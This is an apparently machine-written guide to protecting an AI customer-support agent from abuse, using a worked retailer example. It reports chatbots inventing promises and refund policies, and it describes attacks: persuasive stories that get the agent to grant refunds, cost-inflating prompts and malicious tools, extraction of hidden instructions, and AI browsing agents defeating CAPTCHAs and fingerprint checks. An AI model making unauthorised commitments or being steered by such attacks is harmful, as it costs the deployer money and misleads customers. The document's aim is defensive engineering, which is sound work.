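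Checks on payments do not stop an agent from making promises. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too generous. The chatbot lacked the authority to quote a price. Withdrawing a promise may not free a business from liability. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a Canadian case, Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days after his flight. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invent.

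The legal argument rests on apparent authority, which means that a company can be bound if its own conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on its agent. Someone who tricked the agent into making a promise would have a weaker case, but the company might still have to contest it. The company can avoid much of this problem by having code write any sentence that commits it to an amount, and only after the checks have passed.

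### Limits across all sessions

Ordinary permission checks examine one request at a time. This is enough for a standard return, where code can confirm that the warehouse has the item, but not for a goodwill refund, which a shop pays outside its normal rules, for example to apologise for a late parcel. Code can confirm the order and cap the amount, but a person or an AI agent still has to judge whether the customer deserves the money. If an attacker gets $60 with one story, repeating it in 1,000 sessions could bring in $60,000, and every payment would pass the checks.

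To prevent this, the deployer needs to count exceptions across all customers. A daily ceiling limits the total, and an alarm alerts staff when one type of exception becomes unusually common. An automatic stop prevents the agent from granting that type of exception until a person restores its permission. Each type needs its own count, because a jump from two address changes to 20 would be hard to notice in a total of several thousand actions.

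The code also has to reserve each refund's amount against the daily ceiling before paying it. Otherwise, hundreds of simultaneous sessions could each issue a refund that fits under the ceiling on its own, and together go far over it.

### A threshold for the example retailer

Suppose the retailer's agent grants an average of 40 goodwill refunds a day, none above $60, and the daily count has a standard deviation, a measure of its usual spread, of 8. If the refunds were unrelated, the standard deviation would be about 6.3, the square root of 40. Real counts vary more because one late lorry can affect many customers, so the retailer should measure the spread from its own records.

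The retailer sets an alarm at 64 refunds, three standard deviations above the average, and an automatic stop at 80, five standard deviations above. If the counts follow a bell curve, chance alone will set off the alarm about once every two years. A snowstorm could set it off sooner, which is a good reason to have the alarm only alert a person.

Suppose the attacker finds a story that works in 10% of sessions. Without a stop, 5,000 sessions would bring in 500 refunds, or $30,000. With the stop, if attackers and customers arrive evenly through the day, total refunds reach the limit of 80 in less than four hours, and about 74 of them, worth $4,440, go to the attacker. Even an attacker who takes all 80 in the first few minutes gets only $4,800. The stop limits the day's loss to that amount whatever story the attacker uses, but if staff restore the agent's power to issue refunds without finding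 the cause, they risk losing the same amount again the next day.

The thresholds are much less useful against the original attack, in which 0.2% of sessions succeed. Ten extra refunds a day raise the expected daily total from 40 to 50, which would set off the alarm on only about one day in 20. A weekly count works better. The normal weekly total is 280, with a standard deviation of about 21 if the days are independent, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 344. Ten successes a day would raise the expected weekly total to 350, giving the retailer a slightly better than even chance of noticing the attack within the week.

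### Triggering the stop on purpose

An automatic stop also lets an attacker deny service to real customers. An attacker using the story that works 10% of the time needs about 800 sessions to get 80 refunds. At the retailer's assumed prices, the sessions cost $24 and the 80 accounts cost $40. If the attacker does this just after midnight, none of the 40 customers who would normally receive a goodwill refund that day can get one from the agent, and the attacker keeps the $4,800.

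The retailer should count refunds granted, not requests, toward the stop, so that an attacker must at least find a story that gets a refund before triggering it. If requests counted, a few hundred failed attempts at three cents each could trigger the stop.

It can also limit what the stop affects. Order tracking and standard returns can continue because code checks them fully. Customers with a long order history can have a separate ceiling, so an attacker with 500 new accounts uses up only the allowance for new customers. An attacker with stolen accounts would get around this, but those are harder to obtain than new ones.

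Requests that the agent can no longer approve have to go to staff, and the attacker can flood staff with requests too. In the example, the stop takes effect with about 4,250 attack sessions still to come. If each one asks for a person and takes five minutes, staff face about 350 hours of work, with about 34 genuine requests mixed in. Long waits may also have legal consequences. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January 2027 businesses must try to connect California customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back. The retailer therefore needs to decide before an attack how it will order the queue, for example by serving customers with past purchases first.

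## Rate limits and quotas

A rate limit restricts how fast a customer can use the agent, and a quota restricts their total use over a longer period. Both reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. At a success rate of 0.2%, the example retailer has to stop a campaign after about 25 attempts to keep the attacker's chance of success at 5%. Whether a limit can do that depends mostly on what the deployer counts and what each count is tied to.

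### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a limit is the token bucket, an algorithm that gives each account an imaginary bucket of credits. Engineers call these credits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens, or pieces of words, that a language model processes. The algorithm has four steps:

1. A new account starts with a full bucket of B credits.
2. New credits arrive at a steady rate r. Any that don't fit in the bucket are lost.
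3. When the customer opens a session, the software removes one credit.
4. If the bucket is empty, the session is over the limit.

Rate-limiting software can refuse a session that exceeds the limit, delay it, or mark it and let it through, according to *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook. A support agent could let customers in a marked session track orders but not request refunds.

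In a period of length T, an account can spend at most the B credits it started with and the rT credits that arrive:

maximum number of sessions = B + rT

Suppose B is 5 and a credit arrives every four hours. An account can then open at most 5 + 6 = 11 sessions in a day. A customer who opens three sessions in one morning about a lost parcel won't notice the limit. But each account has its own limit, so 500 accounts can open 5,500 sessions a day. The retailer's attacker makes 5,000 attempts from 500 accounts, or ten from each, and can do so without reaching the limit.

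A deployer can also give each account two buckets and require each session to use a credit from both. Over 30 days, the bucket above allows 185 sessions on its own. Adding a second bucket that holds 15 credits and gains one every two days would reduce that to 30, and a customer could still open 11 sessions in one day. This slows an attacker who spreads sessions over weeks, but not one who uses all 500 accounts in a single day.

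A simpler method counts sessions in a fixed window, such as a calendar day, and then resets to zero. According to API7's *Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances*, up to twice the limit can pass in a short time around the reset. With a limit of 11 a day, an account could open 22 sessions within minutes around midnight.

A sliding window avoids this by always counting the last 24 hours. The exact version stores the time of every session, which takes a lot of storage on a busy website. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats describes an approximation that the internet company Cloudflare uses, which needs only two counters. Suppose a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 0.75 × 42 + 18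 = 49.5. In an analysis of 400 million requests, this method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them. A support agent handles far less traffic, so its deployer can usually use the exact version.

### What to count

An attacker can get around a limit on only the number of sessions by making each session longer, and around a limit on messages by sending longer ones. Model tokens are a better measure of cost. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens for businesses that use its models. Input tokens matter because a model normally processes the whole conversation again for each reply, so a session with twice as many messages can cost much more than twice as much.

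Tool calls need a separate count because someone who looks up 50 orders in a session may be guessing order numbers. A customer with one missing parcel needs only a few lookups.

These counts don't identify an attacker who wants a refund, because the attacker's sessions may be no longer than a genuine customer's. Refusals are more informative, because nearly all of the attacker's attempts fail, whereas few genuine customers have several requests refused in a week. If the retailer stops considering refund requests from an account after three refusals, 500 accounts get about 1,500 attempts instead of 5,000, and the expected number of successes falls from ten to three.

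Refusals are hard to recognise. Code can count the refund requests it blocks, but sometimes the model turns a customer down in conversation without calling any tool. A second model could label each finished session as granted, refused or unresolved, though it would make some mistakes.

Failed identity checks are easy to count, and they need the strictest limit because an attacker can guess the answer. If the check asks for a fixed four-digit code, an attacker has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it with five different guesses and a 1 in 2 chance with 5,000.

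### What to count it against

The deployer also has to choose what each count belongs to, which engineers call the key. Every key has its own weaknesses:

| Key | How an attacker gets around it | Who else the limit may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Uses many addresses | People on a shared office, campus or mobile network |
| Device | Imitates new devices | People who share a computer |
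| Account | Opens or steals more accounts | Heavy users |
| Payment method | Obtains more cards | Families who share a card |
| Order or customer record | Moves on to another one | The rightful owner |
| Whole service | Cannot get around it | Every customer |

Network addresses are a poor basis for a tight limit because many customers can share one. Suppose 400 of the retailer's customers share an address on a mobile network, and each has a 2% chance of opening a session on a given day. They would open eight sessions a day on average, but would exceed a limit of 11 about one day in nine just by chance. A limit high enough to avoid this would stop only a flood of traffic from a single address.

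When an attacker wants one particular thing, limiting attempts per order or customer record works much better than limiting them per requesting account. Suppose an attacker with 500 accounts wants to take over another customer's account. A limit of 11 sessions per account per day lets them make 5,500 attempts in a day, and they will almost certainly succeed. If the limit is five failed attempts against the customer's record, whoever makes them, the chance of success is about 1%. Opening another 500 accounts doesn't help, because the attacker can't create more copies of that record. Similarly, a limit of one goodwill refund per order holds whichever account asks.

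This works only if every request about a record goes through a tool that identifies the record and updates its count. The agent should not discuss an order or a customer's details until it has called that tool.

A limit per record does not protect against an attacker who will accept any customer's account. They can still make 5,000 attempts by trying five times on each of 1,000 records. The retailer can detect this by counting failed identity checks across the whole service and setting an alarm on the total, as it does for refunds.

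An attacker can also use up the five attempts to lock out the real owner. The retailer can limit the damage by blocking only further identity checks through the agent and leaving the owner another way to access the account, such as a code sent to the phone number on file.

Some attackers aren't after a particular record. They can extract the agent's hidden instructions or use its model for free in any session, so the deployer has to rely on the other rate-limit keys.

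An attacker cannot get around a limit on the whole service, but can trigger it on purpose, like the automatic stop on refunds. Even if the deployer sets no such limit, its model supplier may. Anthropic applies its limits to each organisation, so all of a deployer's customers share them. On its standard tiers, an organisation that reaches its monthly spending cap loses access until the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. A deployer on such a plan needs an alarm well below the cap, or an attack early in the month could shut down its agent for weeks.

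### Attacks on the bill

Some attackers try to make each request as expensive as possible. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested messages that make a model keep rechecking its own answer. On one set of school mathematics problems, the replies became 31.5 times as long.

The researchers then tested common defences on a simulated service. Requests arrived every two to four seconds for 50 minutes, and 10% of them were attacks. The attacker had 20 accounts and five network addresses, while 200 other accounts sent ordinary requests. The server was handling 2.2 requests at a time without the attack and 17.4 with it. The table shows how far three defences reduced that load:

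| Defence | Attacker uses one account or address | Attacker rotates |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap of $5 per account | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Throttling accounts | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Blocking addresses | 7.4 | 19.3 |

A token bucket limiting each user to 20 requests and 10,000 model tokens a minute left the load at 16.4. Blocking addresses appeared to do worse than no defence once the attacker rotated addresses, so small differences between these figures probably mean little.

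The limits failed largely because they were too loose. The attacker sent only about 100 requests, or five per account over 50 minutes, so a limit of 20 a minute had no effect. Each attack request used 10,000 to 15,000 output tokens, so each account used 50,000 to 75,000, below the roughly 100,000 that the $5 cap allowed. The ordinary accounts sent nearly as many requests each, so no limit on requests could have separated the two groups. A quota of 20,000 output tokens per account would have stopped each attacking account after about two requests.

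Limiting every reply to 8,192 tokens worked better, reducing the load to 6.2. Rotation doesn't weaken this limit, because it applies to each request separately. Miao and colleagues warn that a much lower limit would cut off legitimate long answers. That is a serious drawback for a general-purpose model but a smaller one for a support agent, whose answers are usually short.

A token limit on each reply is not enough when an agent can call tools repeatedly, because the limit applies separately to each step. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious tool that makes an agent call it several times, with a long message each time, before it returns the right answer. The customer still gets what they asked for, but the agent used up to 658 times as many output tokens. The attacker here controls the tool rather than an account, so the threat applies to deployers whose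 agents use other companies' tools.

Zhou and colleagues also tried limits on the tokens and tool calls in a session. The attack still succeeded in most cases, because it used as much of the allowance as it could. But they counted an attack as successful if it produced the long chain of calls and the agent completed the task, so a success under a tight limit may cost the deployer little. In one set of tests, the attack raised a model's average output from 260 tokens to 81,830, or 315 times as much. A limit of 3,000 tokens per session would have kept output to less than 12 times the original average.

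A deployer can also try to recognise expensive requests before they reach the model. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing each message with known attacks, then searching it for known attack text, and finally using a language model to judge it. When an attack gets through, SHIELD adds it to its collection of known attacks.

The researchers reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100. SHIELD scored between 95 and 100 on four types of attack. A simpler filter that flags statistically unusual text did about as well on three of them but scored only 37 on the fourth, which used fluent, meaningful prose.

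These scores don't show how SHIELD would perform on a support agent's traffic, where attacks may be much rarer than in the test data. The researchers used only 100 messages, some of them attacks, to choose a first-stage threshold that produced no false alarms on the ordinary ones. The actual false-positive rate could easily be 3%, which would mean 600 false alarms a day for the retailer if each session had one message.

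The checks also slow the agent down. The three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. An attack caught early skips the last stage, but a genuine message has to pass all three, so honest customers wait almost two seconds longer for every reply. A cap on tokens adds no such delay and doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

### Support agents as free AI models

People who use a support agent as a free general-purpose model also raise the bill, usually without meaning any harm. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), a CIO.com article, quotes a security specialist who estimates that an ordinary support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a programming question more than 2,000. If 5% of the retailer's 20,000 daily sessions cost ten times the usual ten cents, its daily bill would rise from $2,000 to $2,900.

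Nobody seems to have measured how often people use customer service bots for unrelated requests, and the evidence is mainly individual cases. The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support* describes an early case in which visitors asked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot for a Python script. CIO.com got Amazon's customer service bot to answer off-topic requests, and CX Foundation (2026) reported that Amazon had not tightened its restrictions.

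The Chipotle case is disputed. A company spokesperson told CIO.com that the viral post was faked and that Chipotle's assistant, Pepper, did not use generative AI and could not write code. Gizmodo names two developers who built working software on top of Pepper, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement.

Some experts doubt that the problem matters. One consultant asked CIO.com why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. A Gartner analyst said that most large organisations either pay a flat fee or run their own models. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that companies may do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving their customers.

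It is reasonable to ignore people who type the occasional question. A coding tool connected to a chatbot can make far more requests, because it can run for hours without anyone typing. The developer who connected the chatbot Pepper to such a tool also published a guide to doing the same with other companies' chatbots.

Token quotas suit this problem because they limit cost directly. With 3,000 output tokens per session and 11 sessions a day, an account gets at most 33,000 tokens, which is plenty for support but very little for a coding tool. Users can get around the session limit by splitting a task into smaller parts, but each part still counts towards the daily total. Customers with complicated problems may also reach the session limit, so the agent should offer them a person or a contact form instead of stopping mid-answer. If the agent doesn't require a login, the deployer can count usage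 only by network address and device, and may want to ask for a login after the first few messages.

### Setting a limit from customer records

To choose a limit, the deployer should look at how much genuine customers use the agent. Suppose the retailer's 20,000 daily sessions come from 16,000 customers. Of these, 15,700 open between one and three sessions, 220 open four or five, 75 open between six and 11, and five open more than 11. The retailer can then compare the effects of different limits:

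| Daily limit per account | Customers over the limit | Maximum sessions from 500 attacking accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 5,500 |
| 5 | 80 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 300 | 1,500 |

The average of 1.25 sessions per customer would have been a poor guide for setting the limit, because it affects only the heaviest users. Some of them may be among the retailer's best customers, such as an office manager who orders for 50 people.

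Lowering the limit from 11 to 3 would affect 60 times as many customers. It would cut the attacker's sessions from 5,000 to 1,500, but the attacker could get back to 5,000 by buying about 1,170 more accounts for about $580.

Setting different limits for new and established customers is a better compromise. Anthropic starts some new organisations on lower limits and raises the limits as the organisations build up a history. If the retailer allows two sessions a day to accounts that have never completed an order, 500 new accounts get 1,000 sessions a day between them, while an established customer such as the office manager can have a limit of 30. The retailer should check the records of genuine new customers separately, since some may need help with their first order.

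The records can be misleading. If they include an earlier attack, heavy use will look more normal than it is. Once a limit is in force, completed sessions will never exceed it, so the retailer also has to record the sessions it turns away. Before enforcing a limit, the retailer can test it for a few weeks without blocking anyone to see which customers would have been affected. The trial should include a busy period, such as the weeks after Christmas, when many people return presents.

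A limit can also depend on recent use. Anthropic's "ramp limits" allow an organisation its highest recent use per minute plus a fixed step, so traffic can grow only gradually. A support agent could apply the same rule to each account, but a patient attacker could raise their own limit by slowly increasing their use. Anthropic therefore stops the increase at the organisation's ordinary rate limit, and a deployer would need a fixed maximum too.

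## Recognising automated clients and making new accounts costly

A limit on each account holds an attacker back only if more accounts are hard to get. The attacker in the retailer example pays 50 cents per account and can buy hundreds. A deployer can try to detect when software, rather than a person, is opening accounts and sessions. It can also make a new account cost more than an attacker can earn with it. Detecting software has become harder now that AI agents can operate ordinary web browsers, and less useful because some of those agents work for genuine customers.

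### Network addresses

Every connection comes from a network address, and commercial services rate addresses by who owns them and what traffic they have sent before. An address in a data centre looks suspicious because few customers connect from one. This check, called network reputation, happens before the page loads and requires no action from the customer.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) measured how well IP address reputation works against AI agents. The researchers built test websites with different defences and visited them with 12 automated tools, including six AI agents that operate a browser. Agents running on the researchers' own computers used the researchers' addresses, so reputation could not reveal them. Two agents that run in the cloud, BrowserUse and Skyvern, appeared to use mostly household internet connections,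 and the reputation service traced only 1% to 2% of their addresses to hosting companies. Even simple scripts got past one of Cloudflare's free tools, probably because they came from a university network with a good reputation.

Some attackers are less careful. Cyber Security News reports that the identity company Okta counted over 105,000 fraudulent sign-up attempts for an AI video service's free trial from 251 addresses, or about 420 per address. A cap of 50 sign-ups per address would have blocked at least 88% of them or forced the attackers to find many more addresses.

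### Browser and device fingerprints

A fingerprint is a set of technical details that together help distinguish one client from another. The server receives some of them directly, such as the encryption options a client offers when it connects. A script in the page collects others, including the browser version, screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. A detector checks for values that are typical of automation tools and values that contradict each other.

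Fayolle and colleagues trained a program to identify which tool, or a human, had made each visit:

| Information used | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Network address | 60% |
| Encryption options | 45% |
| Address and encryption options | 81% |
| Browser details | 93% |
| All of them | 99% |

The program had to name the exact tool, so mistaking one agent for another counted as an error even though both are software. The human visits came from just two Linux computers, so the results give little idea of how many real customers the program would wrongly flag, since customers use thousands of different devices.

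Several tools have a "stealth" setting meant to hide automation, but it often made them easier to detect. One tool reported an outdated browser version in one place and its true version in another. BrowserUse's stealth mode connected directly from a data centre, and the reputation service flagged 98% of its addresses.

Fingerprints did worse in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of seven browsing agents and 56 students. A program using only browser details reached an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 82 out of 100. Three of the agents ran in ordinary browsers and produced identical fingerprints on the same computer. None matched a student's fingerprint, but the students used their own computers, and *FP-Agent* warns that such matches could occur in practice. An agent working inside a customer's own browser may have the same fingerprint that the deployer already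 trusts.

### Typing and timing

Behaviour gave much clearer results. Wang and colleagues recorded how agents and students typed, scrolled and moved the mouse while they booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum. Some agents inserted whole passages at once, and those that pressed keys averaged less than ten milliseconds between keystrokes. The students typed far more slowly and irregularly. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while the students' pointers moved continuously across the screen.

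The F1 score was 99.9 with behaviour alone and 100 with browser details added. On a task missing from its training data, the program scored between 63 and 80 with behaviour alone and between 93 and 97 with both. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers these scores, so they may understate how well the program separates people from software. With both kinds of data, the program needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy, and a short support session could be over by then.

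The test data would include only about 109 human sessions, so even a detector that misclassified none of them could have a true false-positive rate of almost 3%, or about 550 false alarms a day for the example retailer. The people in those sessions were also all students at one university, and customers who dictate messages, paste in order numbers or use a screen reader may look more like software than any of those students did.

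The agents were not trying to imitate people, and the researchers expect the differences to shrink as agents become more humanlike. Typing slowly does little to hold back an attacker who can run hundreds of sessions at once.

### Puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people should find easy and software should find hard. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) found that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and that every AI model tested did far worse. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reported success rates of 56.8% for GPT-5.4 and 59.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on a different set of puzzles. An open model trained to solve CAPTCHAs reached 84.2%, and stronger general models have come out since.

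Websites usually offer another puzzle after a failure, so software gets through more often than its single-attempt success rate. According to *COGNITION* (2025), a model with a success rate a little above 40% would get through more than 80% of the time within three attempts. At 57%, the chance would be about 92% if every puzzle were equally hard, but difficulty varies. In the same tests, two types remained practically unsolvable: counting dice and matching rotated objects. A deployer who wants to rely on such a type should first test it on current models.

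Puzzles still stopped many ready-made agents in tests by Fayolle and colleagues, where only three of the six agents solved a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo. When using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of those three, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed every defence, including one that made the browser do a lengthy calculation before letting it in. Attackers can also pay people to solve puzzles for their software.

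In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots fully blocked only one of seven agents, Manus. The controls probably blocked Manus because it identifies itself. Some newer tests examine how a client solves a puzzle as well as its answer. *HLL* (2026), for example, tests agents on ten families of CAPTCHA, and one version also checks the actions they took.

Showing a puzzle in every session is a poor choice. If the retailer's customers fail as often as the people in *Open CaptchaWorld*, about 1,340 of its 20,000 genuine daily sessions would begin with a failed puzzle. Showing puzzles only in sessions that the retailer's detector flags would reduce the initial failures to about 13 a day, because only 200 genuine sessions would get a puzzle.

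### Automated clients that work for customers

Even a perfect test for automation would not identify attackers, because customers may well use agents too, for example to return a lamp. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

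Suppose personal agents open 5% of the retailer's genuine sessions, or 1,000 a day, and the retailer can recognise every automated session without error. On the day of the attack, 5,000 of the 6,000 automated sessions, or 83%, are attack sessions. On the quiet day, with 20 attack sessions, the share is only 2%. Blocking all automation on the quiet day would turn away 50 genuine sessions for every attack session it stopped.

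The retailer can give a personal agent the same limits and powers as the customer who sent it. Once code has confirmed that the lamp is back in the warehouse and the money is going to the original card, it doesn't matter who typed the request. Automation is still useful evidence when combined with other facts. An automated session from a ten-year-old account is ordinary, but it is suspicious when 50 automated sessions come from accounts opened that morning and all ask for goodwill refunds.

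### Signed requests

Personal agents can identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, which is harder to fake than a name in the request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a draft internet standard for this, known as Web Bot Auth. It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
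2. The agent signs its requests with the secret key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the published key from that address and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the request. According to the draft, the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another.

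By default, the signature does not cover the body of a request, which is where a chat message would normally be. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, but until then anyone who has observed one may be able to reuse it on the same website. A deployer can ask agents to sign a digest, a short code calculated from the message, so that the signature won't be valid for a different message.

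Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list four agents that did not take part, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of hostility.

The retailer can use signatures to recognise a familiar agent and let it skip puzzles it might fail. It should not set a tight limit on each signing address, because millions of customers may share a popular agent, much as hundreds can share a mobile network address. An attacker can also subscribe to the same service and use its agent to request refunds with a valid signature, so the limits on accounts, orders and customer records have to apply to signed sessions too.

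### What an account is worth to an attacker

Accounts that one party controls and presents as separate people are called Sybil accounts. If a deployer can't reliably recognise them, it can try to make them unprofitable. The expected value of an account to an attacker, before the price of the account itself, is

value = sessions per account × (chance of success × gain − cost per session)

For the example retailer, each session has an expected gain of 12 cents (0.2% of $60) and costs the attacker three cents, leaving nine cents. An account that allows ten sessions is worth 90 cents, so an attacker who pays 50 cents for it can expect a profit. If the account allowed only two sessions, it would be worth 18 cents and the attacker would lose money.

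If the attacker finds a better story and succeeds 10% of the time, two sessions are worth $11.94, and a small increase in the price of accounts would make no difference.

Sign-up gifts also raise the value of a new account. In July 2026, Amazon offered $100 in credits for its cloud service AWS, and another $100 for certain activity, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. A seller of cut-price AI access attributed its low prices to "bonus credits" from accounts it bought. A deployer that gives new customers $10 off should expect people to open accounts just for the discount, and could grant it only with a paid order.

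### What identity checks cost

The best public evidence on account prices concerns phone checks, in which a website sends a code by text message. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge to receive such codes for fake accounts on more than 500 platforms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives these average prices per verification:

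| Platform | Price |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Facebook and Shopify | $0.08 |

Prices also vary with the country of the phone number. The researchers gathered a year of data from four sellers, and one of the researchers called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

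At Shopify's price, a phone check would raise the cost of an account at the example retailer from 50 to 58 cents. The attacker's 500 accounts would cost $40 more, and the attack would still be profitable. At WhatsApp's price, an account would cost $1.52, well above the 90 cents it is worth, but a shop can't assume its verifications would be that expensive.

Other checks differ in what they demand of each side:

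| Check | What the attacker needs | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | An address, which is nearly free to anyone who owns a domain | Click a link |
| Phone | A code, often for about 10 cents | Have a phone and share its number |
| Payment | A working card, possibly stolen | Have a card and enter its details |
| Identity document and live selfie | A stolen or forged identity and a convincing face | Spend several minutes and hand over sensitive data |

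Document checks make attackers work harder, but forged documents can pass them. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) profiles the creator of OnlyFake, a website that let anyone produce realistic fake identity documents with AI. A live check is harder to pass. *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Spanish police arrested a man accused of 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in video checks. He allegedly used forged documents, special lighting and more than 320 phone lines, and was exposed when the face-changing software briefly failed.

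The man went to that trouble to get digital certificates, which people use to sign legal documents. A $60 refund is less likely to justify the effort. Attackers will also go to some trouble for access to leading AI models. Anthropic requires an identity document and a live selfie for some new accounts, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. The trade site Commsrisk says criminals are defeating the company's phone, card and biometric checks. Earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in campaigns to copy its models.

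A shop should reserve document checks for rare and valuable requests, because few people would upload a passport to ask about a product. A completed purchase is a better general test because it costs an attacker money, while genuine customers make purchases anyway.

### Forged fingerprints at Amazon

Amazon's coding tool Kiro gives free accounts limited use of Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon relies on fingerprints to protect those accounts. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) examines an openly published program that creates such accounts in bulk and pools their allowances. Sellers offer access through accounts like these at 6% of Anthropic's price.

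Amazon's sign-in page runs a script that collects details of the visitor's device and behaviour, encrypts them and sends them to Amazon. The account-creating program sends invented details instead. As Dekker explains, the encryption proves only that the details arrived intact, not that a real browser produced them. A deployer should therefore check everything a client reports about itself against what the server can observe directly. For example, the encryption options a client offers should match the browser it identifies itself as.

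The retailer can also recognise invented fingerprints by how their values vary across accounts. The program randomised the behavioural details for each account but took the device details from fixed lists, so a large group of its accounts would look abnormal even if each one looked normal. Suppose a program chooses evenly among 20 graphics chips, one of which appears in only one in 2,000 genuine accounts. If it created 500 accounts, about 25 would show that chip, 100 times as many as the retailer would expect among 500 genuine accounts.

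A program that picks each device detail separately at random will eventually describe a phone that nobody makes, because a real phone model comes with a particular screen and graphics chip. The deployer can look for combinations that never occur among customers with a long order history, although a newly released phone will also be unfamiliar at first.

These tests work less well against copies of real fingerprints. Castle's *Fingerprint harvesting in the bot ecosystem* describes how attackers collect fingerprints from genuine devices and replay them, so the details are consistent. An exact copy may still stand out if it appears on too many accounts.

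### Anonymous tokens

Fingerprints and identity checks both require customers to give up some privacy. Cryptography offers another way to limit use. A trusted organisation, the issuer, gives each person a fixed number of digital tokens, and the deployer accepts one per session without learning who is using it. Unlike the credits in a token bucket, these tokens stay on the customer's device.

One version uses a blind signature. The issuer has a public number e and a secret number d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large public number.

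1. The customer's device picks a random number m and a second random number r, which serves as a disguise. It sends the issuer m × r^e.
2. The issuer checks that the customer has some of today's allowance left. It raises the disguised number to the power d, which gives m^d × r, and sends back the result.
3. The device divides by r. This leaves m^d, the issuer's signature on m.
4. The device gives m and m^d to the deployer, who raises m^d to the power e, confirms that the result is m, and records m so that nobody can spend it twice.

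The issuer never sees m, so it can't connect the token to the person even if it later compares records with the deployer. Real systems sign a hash of m so that users can't multiply two signatures to forge a third. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that future defences may rely more on the related Private Access Tokens and Private State Tokens.

A limit per person is only as reliable as the issuer's method of telling people apart. If the issuer requires only a phone number, an attacker can pass as another person for about ten cents. People can also sell tokens they don't need. The deployer can't tell which tokens came from the same person, so it loses evidence that could link a campaign's sessions.

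Tokens are therefore best suited to questions that don't require a login, such as those about opening hours or the returns policy. The tokens would let the retailer limit free use of its model without tracking every visitor. A customer requesting a refund has to identify an order anyway, so anonymity would have little benefit.

### Graduated trust

A deployer does not have to decide at sign-up whether an account is genuine. The lower session limit for new accounts can be part of a wider system called graduated trust, in which an account also starts with small powers and gains more as it builds up a history that would be expensive to fake. The example retailer might use these levels:

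| Account history | Sessions | Goodwill refunds by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No completed order | Two a day, five in total | None |
| One paid order, past its return date | Five a day | One per order, up to $20 |
| Several orders over at least six months | Up to 30 a day | One per order, up to $60 |

The total limit of five matters because, with only a daily limit, an attacker gets more attempts the longer an account survives. At two sessions a day, an account that lasted ten days would allow 20 attempts.

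If the retailer waits for the return date to pass, an attacker can't buy something, qualify for a refund and then send the item back. Suppose the attacker buys a $20 item and resells it at a loss of $5. At a success rate of 0.2%, each session has an expected profit of one cent, so the attacker would need 500 sessions to recover the loss. With a story that works 10% of the time, three sessions would be enough, so the retailer still needs its daily ceiling on refunds.

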